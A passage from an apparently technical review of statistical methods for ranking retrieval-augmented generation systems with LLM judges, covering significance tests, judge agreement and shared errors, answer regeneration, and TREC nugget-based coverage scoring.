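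Whether the tests are one-sided or two-sided matters as much as the grouping. The plan called for one-sided tests, but the published group-aware p-values appear to be two-sided. Comparisons that GADMEC lost also have small p-values, and the exact values correspond to 60, 40, 8 and 24 of the 1,024 combinations, which are all even numbers, as expected when counting in both directions. If the published values are two-sided, one-sided tests would make all four results significant at 0.05 and two at 0.0125.

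Chacón Sartori and García attribute the stricter results to differences between groups, whose win rates had a standard deviation of about 12 points. But with only 20 questions per group, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11. Much of the strictness probably comes from estimating the spread from just ten groups, so adding groups would help more than adding questions to the existing groups.

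### A second judge

The researchers then had a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, evaluate six comparisons that Claude Opus 4.7 had already judged. Two of these compared the keyword formula BM25 with a hybrid version of GADMEC that also rewards keyword matches. In materials science, the rates for Opus 4.7 differ slightly from those above because they cover only the questions that both judges evaluated.

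| Comparison | Win rate, Opus 4.7 | Win rate, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GADMEC–greedy, computer science | 57.4% | 57.4% | 87.0% |
| GADMEC–greedy, materials science | 58.7% | 61.1% | 84.9% |
| GADMEC–MMR, computer science | 60.1% | 62.2% | 85.5% |
| GADMEC–MMR, materials science | 62.1% | 59.4% | 86.4% |
| Hybrid–BM25, computer science | 57.0% | 52.0% | 83.0% |
| Hybrid–BM25, materials science | 43.7% | 41.7% | 77.0% |

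The judges agree on the direction of all six results, but their agreement on the hybrid in computer science is weak evidence because the second judge's 52.0% is well within noise of an even split. With Opus 4.7 as the judge, the same comparison had a p-value of 0.0007. GADMEC's win rate against the greedy baseline was slightly higher, but its p-value was 0.052, presumably because the hybrid's lead was more even across groups. A small p-value indicates that one judge's preference is consistent across questions, but another judge's preference could still be weaker.

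Two judges can also agree often because they share mistakes, so their agreement rate alone doesn't show how accurate they are. If both favour long answers, for instance, they will often make the same mistake. Ignoring ties, two judges who err independently would agree on 87% of pairs if each were right 93% of the time. Two judges who are each right only 80% of the time would reach the same agreement rate if both were wrong on the same 13.5% of pairs, instead of the 4% expected by chance.

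Studies with known correct answers find that judges share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, mostly on whether one sentence follows from another. If the average correlation between the errors of *k* judges is *r*, the judges are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With *r* = 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding any number of similar judges could raise this only to 1/*r*, about 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. On a task with pairwise preferences, the nine were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

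More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 preference pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models to a larger panel of frontier judges doubled its effective number of judges to 3.8, but the expanded panel's majority vote was less accurate (91.5%) than the three judges' majority vote (93.3%).

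Asking one model several times adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by Qwen3 judges on one dataset, so five votes provide little more information than one. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget*, propose concentrating repeated calls on the items whose scores vary most from call to call, since repetition helps most there.

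Pooling all the judges' votes as if they were separate observations exaggerates the evidence. Hossain and colleagues drew sets of 100 pairs, with ten small judges voting on each pair. On one type of question, the pooled test was significant in 79% of sets, while a test that counted each pair once was significant in 52%. The extra significant results were correct, because the preferred answers were better in this experiment, but they overstated how much evidence 100 pairs provide.

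A panel also doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Instead of running nine judges on 200 questions, an evaluator could run one judge on 1,800 questions for the same price and make the interval a third as wide. A second judge is still useful for checking a sample.

Detecting a bias that all the judges share requires outside evidence, usually human labels. Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a judge prefers A on 57% of 200 questions. On 50 of these, chosen at random, people prefer A on 52% and the judge on 58%. In its simplest form, the correction subtracts the 6-point difference from 57%, giving 51%. The corrected figure is less precise than the judge's own. If the squared correlation between the judge and the people is 0.4, the lowest value Arawjo considers worthwhile, the combined data are as precise as 50/(1 − 0.4 × 0.75), or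 about 71, human labels. The interval is then about ±12 points.

### Regenerating the answers

Most language models choose each token partly at random, so a system may answer the same question differently the next time. Most pairwise rankings use one stored answer per question, and their intervals don't show how the ranking would change if the systems answered again.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested six Llama models without retrieval in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. Each model answered 500 questions ten times, and GPT-4o compared the answers. The models used either their own random numbers or the same ones, a method called coupled generation, under which two identical models would write identical answers. The table shows average win rates for the top two models, with ties counted as non-wins.

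| Model | Independent generation | Coupled generation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.6% (joint first) | 36.7% (first) |
| The same model compressed to 8 bits | 38.3% (joint first) | 35.6% (second) |

The published margins of error are ±0.2 points. Margins that small would require more than 200,000 independent verdicts, so they can't include the uncertainty from using only 500 questions, and the 1.1-point gap might not hold on other questions.

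Corvelo Benz and colleagues also prove that the two methods can rank systems differently even with unlimited data. In their example, three models answer two prompts, and each prompt has one good and one bad answer.

| Model | Chance of a good answer, prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average win rate, independent | Average win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 15.5% (third) | 5.3% (first) |
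| 2 | 48% | 90% | 15.7% (second) | 2.3% (third) |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 16.2% (first) | 3.0% (second) |

The reversal depends on how ties count. Coupling creates more ties, but on each prompt it leaves the difference between a model's wins and losses unchanged. If ties counted as half wins, both methods would rank the models 1, 3, 2. An evaluator can therefore avoid the reversal without coupling by counting ties this way, though the proof covers only prompts with two possible answers.

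Writing several answers per question reduces the random variation but costs money that could pay for new questions. In *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) measured this trade-off for a RAG system that makes four searches before answering. They compared two ways of planning the searches and scored short answers by word overlap with gold answers (F1, on a scale of 0 to 100). All three designs used about 34 million tokens.

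| Questions | Search runs per question | Answers per run | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 points |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 points |

Using more questions gave the most precise comparison. Generating five answers instead of one for each of the 174 questions lowered the standard error only from 1.67 to 1.54. Long answers compared by a judge may vary more than these short factual ones, so a team should regenerate answers for a sample of its own questions before relying on one answer per question.

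In the same study, setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduced disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4% but did not make the comparison more precise. Setting it to zero also changes the system being tested, so Miller advises against it unless users will get that setting too. When each system has answered every question several times, the interval can cover variation across both questions and runs. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) does this with a bootstrap that resamples the questions and, separately, each system's runs.

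### Tests for a legal RAG comparison

In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure for comparing legal research systems at Bloomberg. Two RAG systems answered 117 queries. GPT-4o evaluated the answers to each query ten times, and a majority vote decided the result. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between the two systems' scores by size and compares the rank totals for each system. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction because they were testing several qualities at once.

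The system with better retrieval and answers generated by GPT-4 scored higher on relevance, completeness and correctness. The older system scored higher on readability and on avoiding extrinsic hallucination, which usually means claims the sources don't support. A single overall win rate would not have shown these differences.

The Wilcoxon test suits graded scores because it uses the size of each difference. Plain wins and losses all differ by the same amount, so the test does little more than count wins. It also assumes that queries are independent, so questions about the same case or statute would need a test that accounts for the grouping. Ten votes per query reduce the effect of the judge's randomness, but the evidence still comes from 117 queries, and the votes don't measure how the systems' answers would vary if they were run again.

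Pradhan and colleagues also show why a report should name its measure of agreement. GPT-4o's ratings of search relevance exactly matched those of human raters 56% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.35, while Gwet's AC2, which gives credit for near misses and is less sensitive to lopsided ratings, was 0.78.

### What a report should state

Miller recommends publishing the numbers of questions and groups along with standard errors and paired differences, and Arawjo adds a checklist for studies that use LLM judges. For a pairwise ranking of RAG systems, readers need the following:

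- the number of questions, their source, the number of related groups, and whether the evaluator fixed these numbers in advance (Chacón Sartori and García, for example, disclose that they planned 100 questions per field and used 200)
- the number of answers each system wrote per question, and the settings it used
- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, the number of verdicts per pair, and how the evaluator handled the order of the answers
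- wins, losses and ties for every pair of systems, including pairs the text doesn't discuss
- an interval for each win rate and each rank, and whether it comes from resampling questions, groups or single verdicts
- the test, whether it is one-sided or two-sided, the threshold, the number of comparisons and the correction
- a second judge's win rates beside the first's, with the name of any agreement measure
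- the number of human labels, if any, and how the evaluator chose which items to label

A file with every verdict, labelled by question, group, order and run, lets readers recalculate the intervals and repeat the tests under other assumptions.

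## Whether the rankings agree with people and with reference-based scores

A narrow interval means that a ranking would come out much the same on other questions, but not that people would rank the systems the same way. Evaluators test agreement with people at two levels. Pair-level agreement is the share of single comparisons on which the judge and a person choose the same answer. System-level agreement is how closely the judge's final ranking matches people's, usually measured by Kendall's tau. A judge can do well at one level and badly at the other. In TREC 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues check automatic relevance labels at both levels, using Cohen's kappa for the labels and tau for the rankings.

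### Random mistakes and one-sided mistakes

Suppose people prefer system A's answer to system B's on 60% of questions. One judge agrees with them on 65% of questions, and its mistakes are random. It picks A on 65% of the questions where people prefer A and on 35% of the rest, so A's win rate is 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 53%. Another judge agrees with people on 85% of questions, but all its mistakes favour B, perhaps because B writes longer answers. A's win rate is then 60% − 15% = 45%.

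| Judge | Agreement with people | A's win rate | Chance that A ranks first, 200 questions | Chance with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 65% | 53% | about 80% | about 97% |
| Mistakes that favour B | 85% | 45% | about 8% | below 0.1% |

The judge that makes more mistakes usually ranks the systems in the right order, while the more accurate judge usually does not. Adding questions makes both outcomes more certain, so it helps only the first judge.

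*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) compares fully automatic nugget scores with scores based mostly on human work. How closely they agree depends heavily on how much the scores are averaged first. The last column converts tau into a share of pairs, assuming no ties.

| What the two methods put in order | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Every single score (one submission on one topic) | 0.324 | 66% |
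| Submissions within one topic, averaged over topics | 0.518 | 76% |
| Submissions by their average over 21 topics | 0.783 | 89% |

The first figure is probably also low because it mixes topics with different lists of facts. The other two better isolate the effect of averaging.

Human assessors can also disagree on relevance labels yet produce similar system rankings. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, cite an older TREC experiment in which two independent sets of human labels had a kappa of 0.52, but the resulting rankings of search systems had a tau of 0.90. They suggest a tau of 0.9 as the minimum for replacing human labels with automatic ones.

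### GPT-4.1 and nuggets against human votes

The most direct test on RAG answers uses human votes from Search Arena, where people compare chatbots that search the web. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues took an early release of about 7,000 comparisons and kept the 5,103 in which the user asked a single question. In longer conversations, one vote covers several answers, so it doesn't show which answer the user preferred. Users chose the first answer in 1,714 comparisons and the second in 1,761. They voted for a tie in 20.5% and called both answers bad in another 11.4%.

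The researchers tried to predict these votes with GPT-4.1 in two ways. In the first, the model judged the answers pairwise, using a prompt adapted from RAGElo. It was given each battle once, with the question and the two answers in random order but without the retrieved passages. In the second, it drew up a list of about 12 nuggets for each battle and checked both answers against it. The answer with the higher score won, and scores within 0.07 of each other counted as a tie.

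The table covers the 3,475 battles in which the user chose a winner. The tie counts are the remainder after subtracting the published agreements and reversals.

| Outcome | GPT-4.1 as judge | Nugget scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the user chose the first answer | 1,137 of 1,714 | 938 of 1,714 |
| Agreed when the user chose the second answer | 1,161 of 1,761 | 924 of 1,761 |
| All agreements | 2,298 (66%) | 1,862 (54%) |
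| Reversals of the user's choice | 1,102 (32%) | 817 (24%) |
| Ties | about 75 (2%) | about 796 (23%) |
| Accuracy when the method names a winner | 68% | 70% |
| Accuracy with ties as half right | 67% | 65% |

The judge agrees with human votes much more often than the nuggets do, but it also reverses them much more often, mostly because it declares fewer ties. When each method names a winner, the judge is right 68% of the time and the nuggets 70%. Giving half credit for ties instead puts the judge ahead by about 2 points. These gaps are small and in opposite directions, so they don't establish that either method predicts votes better.

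The judge declared a tie in only 4.25% of all battles, or about 217, although it was instructed to do so when two answers cited the same sources and gave nearly the same information. At most about 140 of these ties were among the roughly 1,630 battles in which the user had called a tie or rejected both answers, so the judge named a winner in about nine out of ten of those battles. Judging each battle with the answers in both orders, and counting contradictory verdicts as ties, would have produced more ties and probably fewer reversals.

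The nugget method's tie rate depended on a threshold that the researchers chose. They tried values from 0.05 to 0.15 and picked the one that, for battles users had called a tie, came closest to an even split between the first answer, the second answer and a tie. A wider threshold would have produced fewer agreements and fewer reversals. They chose the threshold on the same battles they used for the comparison, but since they set only one number, this probably made little difference to accuracy.

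Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues looked for kinds of question on which nugget scores and users' preferences favoured opposite answers. For example, one user typed only "Potatoes" and preferred an answer about varieties and cooking, but an answer about history and nutrition had the higher nugget score. Such reversals occurred on 19% of ambiguous questions and 15% of those that need a lot of knowledge, but with only 196 ambiguous questions, that gap could be chance. The gap between German (20%) and English (17%) could also be chance.

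GPT-4.1 drew these nuggets partly from the two competing answers, so they are not strictly a fixed reference. Drawing them only from the answers, without the web pages, barely changed agreement with users, which went from 54.7% to 54.8% when the first answer had won and from 52.5% to 52.4% when the second had. The web pages therefore contribute little to the agreement with human votes. That agreement may mostly reflect which answer covers more of the two answers' combined content.

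The study doesn't rank the chatbots, so it can't show whether the judge's mistakes average out. If they were random, a chatbot that wins 60% of users' votes would win about 54% of the judge's verdicts. Detecting a lead that small would take about 1,500 questions instead of 190. If the mistakes favoured particular chatbots, no number of questions would be enough. Each battle also has only one user's vote, so 68% may understate how often the judge picks the better answer.

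### The best method on pairs may not give the best ranking

Arabzadeh and Clarke measured both levels on the same data, although their judge, GPT-4o, assessed retrieved documents rather than answers. They compared several judging methods, including pairwise preferences, grades from 0 to 3 using the UMBRELA prompt, yes-or-no judgments, and nuggets. In the pairwise method, GPT-4o judged each pair in both orders, and they counted contradictory judgments as a tie.

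The pair-level test measured how often each method ranked the higher-graded document first in pairs of documents with different human grades. The system-level test compared each method's ranking of the search systems submitted to three years of TREC's Deep Learning track with the official human ranking.

| Method | Agreement on the best documents against irrelevant ones | Tau, 2019 | Tau, 2020 | Tau, 2021 |
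|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preferences | 91% | 0.911 | 0.852 | 0.816 |
| Grades (UMBRELA) | 79% | 0.920 | 0.894 | 0.890 |
| Nuggets, all counted | 77% | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.769 |

Pairwise preferences matched people best on single pairs, and still agreed with them 71% of the time on average when the choice was between the best documents and acceptable ones. But the grades ranked the systems better in all three years. The yes-or-no labels tied on 77% of the pairs comparing best and acceptable documents, yet they gave the best system ranking of any automatic method in 2020 (0.922) and 2021 (0.904).

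Ties explain part of this. The pair-level test counts a tie as a failure to agree, which penalises any method with few grades. A tie affects a ranking of systems much less, because it favours neither document and the remaining differences add up over many queries.

The experiment also favoured the grades because the human standard was itself made of grades, as Arabzadeh and Clarke point out, and because the pairwise method compared each document with only a few others to save money. Even human labels reached a tau of only 0.92 to 0.96 on this test, because the two rankings used different scoring formulas, so the best automatic methods were close to that limit. The results show that an evaluator can't choose a judge for ranking systems by its agreement on single pairs alone, but they don't show that grades would rank RAG answers better than pairwise judging does.

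### Reproducing a pairwise ranking from cheaper measurements

Thakur and colleagues tested whether simple measurements of each answer could predict the MIRAGE-Bench ranking. GPT-4o compared all 171 pairs of the 19 models on 100 questions in each of 18 languages, at $5 to $10 per question. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts to estimate each model's strength.

The researchers also calculated 11 features of each model's answers. Some used fixed standards, such as whether the answer cited passages that people had labelled relevant and how many words it shared with a reference answer by GPT-4. Others measured whether the cited passages supported the sentences, whether the answer was in the right language, and how a small model, Llama-3 8B, rated its fluency and its overlap with the reference. The researchers then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many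 decision trees, to predict the Bradley–Terry strengths from these features.

The predicted ranking had an average tau of 0.909 with GPT-4o's, so about 8 of the 171 pairs were in a different order. Tau was lowest for German (0.825, or 15 pairs) and highest for Swahili (0.958, or about 4 pairs).

These figures overstate how well the method generalizes, because the random forest was trained on 17 of the 19 models it ranked. A harder test held out four models at a time in seven languages and measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On the models used for training, R² was at least 0.95 in every language. On the held-out models, it was 0.83 in Telugu but 0.50 or lower in the other six, and slightly below zero in Japanese.

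In another test, with Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama-3 70B held out, R² was 0.97 in English and 0.94 in Bengali. Those two models differ so much in size and ability that a rough estimate of quality is enough to place them correctly. Placing a new model of middling quality is harder, and it is the more common task.

Removing the features for language and citation support left the tau unchanged or slightly higher in all seven languages. GPT-4o's ranking can therefore be predicted without checking whether the cited passages support each sentence, although the remaining features include whether the answer cites relevant passages. Llama-3's ratings of fluency and of overlap with GPT-4's answers were the most important features.

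MIRAGE-Bench has no human ranking, so a high tau shows only that the cheap features can reproduce GPT-4o's ranking. The judge and the reference answers both come from OpenAI, whose models ranked near the top. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may favour these models. If the reference answers also favour them, both rankings would be wrong in the same direction and still agree.

### Official TREC rankings as a test

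A better standard would be a set of current RAG systems that people have already assessed. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark for judges from three TREC 2025 tracks. One is the RAG track described earlier. The others are DRAGUN, which asks for reports that help readers assess a news article's credibility, and RAGTIME, which asks for longer reports with citations. The organisers temporarily withhold the official scores so that language model companies can't train on them.

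The benchmark can measure both levels of agreement, including how often a judge's preference between two answers matches the human one. However, none of the baseline judges compares answers in pairs. They grade each answer separately using Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen2.5 72B, both from 2024. Farzi and colleagues also tested a simple formula based on matching words and length. The ranges in the table cover the two language models.

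| Official score | Tau, word-matching formula | Tau, LLM judges | Tau weighted towards the top ranks, LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGUN, support for the reader | 0.53 | 0.40–0.43 | 0.34–0.36 |
| RAG track, essential nuggets | 0.26 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.21–0.33 |
| RAGTIME, nugget coverage | 0.38 | 0.67–0.69 | 0.44–0.47 |
| RAGTIME, coverage and citation support combined | 0.25 | 0.47–0.54 | 0.21–0.28 |

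A tau of 0.5 is well below the 0.9 that Arabzadeh and Clarke suggest, and means that three-quarters of pairs are in the same order. Agreement was lower in every row when mistakes among the leading systems were weighted more heavily, so these judges are better at separating good submissions from bad ones than at finding the best.

On DRAGUN, the formula without a language model agreed with the official ranking better than either LLM judge did. The differences may be partly chance, since that track had only 28 submissions, but they show why a new judge should be compared with a simple baseline. Agreement was higher on RAGTIME, but part of it may arise because the Llama judge and the official evaluator both use Llama models. The official scores come from an automatic evaluator that runs on Llama 3.3 70B, and the Llama judge agreed with them slightly better than the Qwen judge did, on both coverage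 and the combined score. Qwen did better on the other two tracks.

Pairwise judges could do better or worse than these baselines. The obvious next experiment would be to run one on the same submissions, using the same tau and the same weighting towards the top.

### Twelve configurations that were hard to tell apart

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* introduces LASAGNA, a framework for swapping single components of a RAG pipeline, and tests pairwise judging on variants of one pipeline. To check GPT-5.1's pointwise scores, two annotators compared pairs of answers from 12 configurations for faithfulness, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results.

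The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of −0.36, on a scale that runs from −1 to 1, as Kendall's tau does. The data are too weak to show that pairwise judging reversed the order, even though the correlation is negative.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | 123 |
| Judgments by the two annotators | 246 |
| Ties | 195 (79.3%) |
| Judgments that named a winner | 51 |
| Pairs on which the annotators agreed | 114 (92.7%) |
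| Configurations whose strength differed clearly from the average | 1 of 12 |

With only 12 configurations, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.78 to 0.27, which includes zero. The researchers also chose pairs for their nearly equal pointwise scores, so there was little order for the pairwise method to recover.

The annotators were explicitly described as language models, although some of the study's data files have "human_eval" in their names. In a separate check, two human experts scored the faithfulness of 50 answers, and their scores had correlations of 0.83 and 0.77 with GPT-5.1's. This supports the pointwise judge on single answers, but according to the study, 50 answers can't validate a ranking of 122 configurations.

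Without a human ranking of the 12 configurations, the experiment can't show which method was closer to the truth. It supports only the narrower conclusion that when configurations have nearly equal faithfulness scores, LLM annotators' comparisons mostly show no difference, and the few differences they show don't reproduce the pointwise order.

The published pairwise results also don't support the study's claim that its three broad tiers hold under a different protocol, because they cover only the 12 configurations and don't group them into tiers. The better evidence is that GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 put the complete pipelines in the same order when both scored them pointwise. This shows that the order is stable between judges, but it doesn't show that the order is stable between pairwise and pointwise judging.

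In the pairwise results, the three lowest places went to configurations that use corrective RAG, which grades the retrieved passages before answering, and three of the top five went to configurations that draft an answer and then verify it. Across the larger set of 122 configurations, the pointwise scores also favoured drafting and verifying over corrective RAG, by 0.811 to 0.692. This agreement fits poorly with the negative correlation on the 12 configurations, which is another reason not to read much into that correlation.

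### How far apart two systems need to be

Work on a related task shows more clearly how agreement depends on the distance between systems. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models to propose hypotheses from incomplete evidence, such as the facts of an accident before its cause was established. One judge, seed-2.0-pro, ranked the models by comparing their outputs in pairs, in both orders, and also scored each output from 1 to 5 on the same criteria. Each model had two entries, one with a set of analytical techniques and one without, and reference hypotheses drawn from the original expert documents formed the 31st entry.

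Across all 465 pairs of entries, the published ranks give a tau of 0.70, and the disagreements are very unevenly spread.

| Distance in the pairwise ranking | Pairs of entries | Pairs that pointwise scoring reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 places | 140 | 54 (39%) |
| 6 to 10 places | 115 | 14 (12%) |
| More than 10 places | 210 | 2 (1%) |

The two methods disagreed about which entry was better in nearly two out of five pairs when the entries were within five places of each other, but almost never when they were more than ten places apart. Some of the disagreement may arise because the pointwise scores bunched near the top. In the scientific fields, at least 95% of assessments were 4 or higher, so tiny differences decided the order.

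Individual entries can still move a long way. The expert reference came eighth in the pairwise ranking but first in the pointwise one, and one version of GPT-5.4-mini rose from 23rd to 13th. A gap of a few places is therefore weak evidence that one system is better than another, even in a ranking with a fairly high tau.

Zhong and colleagues also had experts make 1,500 pairwise comparisons. The experts' ranking and the judge's had a tau of 0.90, with 95% of pairs in the same order. Tau was 0.97 in finance but only 0.53 in biomedicine, where almost a quarter of pairs were reversed. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the mix of disciplines within biomedicine, and having fewer comparisons in each field probably added noise. Since good overall agreement can hide poor agreement in one field, a team building a medical assistant would need to check agreement in its own field. The experts also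 compared outputs in pairs, so their ranking can be used to check the judge's verdicts but not to determine whether pairwise or pointwise judging is better.

The broad order is likely to hold when the systems differ widely, the evaluator has used enough questions, and the judge's mistakes don't favour particular systems. Variants of one pipeline are often too similar to meet the first condition. An evaluator comparing them can reasonably discard the clear losers, but should treat the leaders as a group unless a different scoring method also separates them.

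The third condition is the hardest to check, because you can't tell from a single agreement figure which systems benefit from the mistakes. An evaluator with some human votes can compare each system's win rate under the judge with its win rate under people on the same questions. In the first example above, both judges lower A's win rate, but only the second moves it to the other side of 50%. Across a full ranking, random mistakes move every system's win rate towards 50%, while a bias raises or lowers some systems' win rates regardless of their quality.

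## What a verdict does not say about missing content

Even when a pairwise ranking matches people's preferences, it doesn't show which facts an answer left out, or how many. Suppose a traveller asks the ferry company a broader question, "What do I need to know about taking a bicycle on the ferry?", and the staff list ten nuggets that a full answer should contain. They mark six as vital, which a good answer must include, and four as okay, which are useful but not essential. Three systems answer the question. In the table, "full" means the answer states the whole fact, and "partial" means it states some of it.

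| Nugget | Importance | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding bicycles are allowed | vital | full | full | full |
| They go free in a bag | vital | full | no | full |
| Without a bag they cost 6 euros each way | vital | full | no | no |
| The 8 a.m. crossing takes no bicycles | vital | no | full | no |
| Ordinary bicycles need a reservation a day ahead | vital | full | partial | no |
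| Ordinary bicycles cost 10 euros each way | vital | no | no | partial |
| Cyclists must board 20 minutes early | okay | full | no | no |
| The bicycle racks are on the lower deck | okay | no | full | no |
| Tickets are refundable until the day before | okay | no | full | full |
| Children's bicycles go free | okay | no | full | no |

A judge that prefers answers with more facts would choose A over C and B over C, and might well call A and B a tie. If ties count as half wins, A and B would then both have a 75% win rate, but the only fact they both state in full is that folding bicycles are allowed. The win rate doesn't show that A needs to add the 8 a.m. restriction or that B needs to add what a folding bicycle costs.

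The verdicts also don't show how good the winners are. A and B each state five of the ten facts, and C states three. The verdicts could easily be the same if A and B stated nine facts and C seven, or if A and B stated three and C one. None of the three systems gives the price for an ordinary bicycle, and ranking them against each other can't reveal that this fact is missing from all of them.

Something similar happened in the TREC 2026 RAG track, where Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026) entered seven systems, described in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*. Before submitting, they had GPT-5.6 Luna compare six of the systems with the organisers' baseline on all 119 questions. Counting ties as half wins, sol-default won 90.3% of its comparisons and facets won 11.3%. In the official evaluation, a checklist written by people for 17 of the questions reversed that order, with facets covering 83% of the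 vital items and sol-default 79%. On 25 other questions, sol-default led by 68% to 63%. These small gaps in coverage may be noise, but it would be hard to guess from the win rates that facets, which lost 105 comparisons, covered most of the vital content. Its shorter answers may have counted against it, averaging 613 words to sol-default's 883.

### How AutoNuggetizer builds and scores a bank

The nugget method dates from TREC's 2003 question-answering track, where assessors listed the facts by hand and checked every answer against the list. AutoNuggetizer uses a language model for both tasks. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes the TREC 2024 version, which ran on GPT-4o and worked in five steps.

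1. **Choosing passages.** Either NIST assessors or UMBRELA, the automatic grader, assess the relevance of the passages that the competing systems retrieved. AutoNuggetizer keeps every passage that is at least related to the question.
2. **Creating nuggets.** GPT-4o works through these passages and keeps updating a list that starts empty. Each nugget has 1 to 12 words. The list holds at most 30, with the most important first.
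3. **Labelling importance.** A separate prompt has GPT-4o label each nugget vital or okay. The software sorts the list by importance and keeps the first 20.
4. **Assigning support.** GPT-4o reads a system's answer with up to ten nuggets at a time and labels each nugget as having full, partial or no support in the answer. It looks for the meaning, so an answer can contain a nugget without sharing any of its words.
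5. **Scoring.** Software calculates the share of nuggets with full support. Partial support earns nothing.

The main score at TREC counts only the vital nuggets:

*V*(strict) = vital nuggets with full support / all vital nuggets.

The all-nugget score gives vital and okay nuggets equal weight:

*A*(strict) = nuggets with full support / all nuggets.

A system's overall score is its average over all questions. For the bicycle question, the two formulas give different orders.

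| Score | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict vital | 4/6 = 0.67 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| All nuggets | 5/10 = 0.50 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 3/10 = 0.30 |

B ties with A on one score and with C on the other, so its rank depends on which facts someone labels vital. People and models label them differently. On the same TREC questions, GPT-4o labelled 66% to 70% of its nuggets vital, while human assessors labelled 59% to 61% of theirs vital.

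### Agreement with human-made scores

Pradeep and colleagues compared fully automatic scores with two kinds of human evaluation, using 45 submissions to TREC 2024. For 36 questions, assessors took about an hour per question to edit a list of nuggets drafted by GPT-4o. For another 20, they took about two and a half hours per question to write the nuggets from scratch. In both cases, the same assessors then checked the answers by hand.

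| Human standard | Questions | Kendall's tau, strict vital | Kendall's tau, all nuggets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited nuggets | 36 | 0.887 | 0.901 |
| Edited nuggets, smaller sample | 20 | 0.826 | 0.838 |
| Nuggets from scratch | 20 | 0.727 | 0.758 |

A tau of 0.887 means that about 6% of submission pairs changed order, and 0.727 means about 14%. The smaller number of questions accounts for part of the drop. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that assessors who start from a draft also stay close to it, which would make the edited nuggets resemble the automatic ones.

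These results support using automatic nuggets to rank systems, but diagnosis depends on single questions, where agreement is much weaker. The average tau within one question was between 0.36 and 0.54, and Pradeep and colleagues consider the method inadequate for debugging individual answers. Agreement improved when people supplied the final nuggets and GPT-4o only checked the answers; with edited nuggets, the average tau for the strict vital score rose from 0.49 to 0.66. A team with a limited budget for human work would therefore do best to spend it on the nugget bank.

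TREC 2025 replaced short questions with requests several sentences long. Under its new procedure, several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted nuggets, and GPT-4.1 merged the drafts and assigned support. The organisers also added a broader measure, the share of a request's parts for which an answer fully states at least one nugget.

Assessors scored 20 submissions by hand on 22 requests. The scores published by Upadhyay and colleagues, rounded to two decimals, give a tau of about 0.82 between the manual and the fully automatic strict vital scores. Of the 190 pairs of submissions, 15 are in the opposite order and eight are tied on one of the scores. When people edited the nuggets and GPT-4.1 only assigned them, tau was about 0.84. The method therefore ranked systems about as well as the year before, on harder questions.

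In the manual scoring, the best of the 20 submissions fully stated only 39% of the vital nuggets, though it addressed 70% of the parts of the requests. The 400-word limit on answers may explain some of the gap, but a pairwise ranking would have shown only that this submission ranked first.

Coverage levels are less reliable than rankings because they depend on who grades. With the same edited nuggets, all 20 submissions scored higher when GPT-4.1 assigned support than when people did, with averages of 0.34 and 0.25. In 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the human assessors. It found full support for 27% of the edited nuggets, compared with their 36%, mainly because it chose "partial" more often. An evaluator can't assume that an LLM is always lenient or always strict, so they need to check a sample of its labels by hand.

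The coverage level depends even more on the nugget bank. For 25 questions in TREC 2026, assessors wrote one set of nuggets and AutoNuggetizer generated another, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked the answers against both. Zendel and colleagues report that the median submission's vital coverage was 0.488 on the human nuggets and 0.155 on the automatic ones. A figure such as "49% coverage" can therefore be interpreted only alongside the bank that produced it, and compared only with scores from the same bank and grader.

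### From a missing fact to its cause

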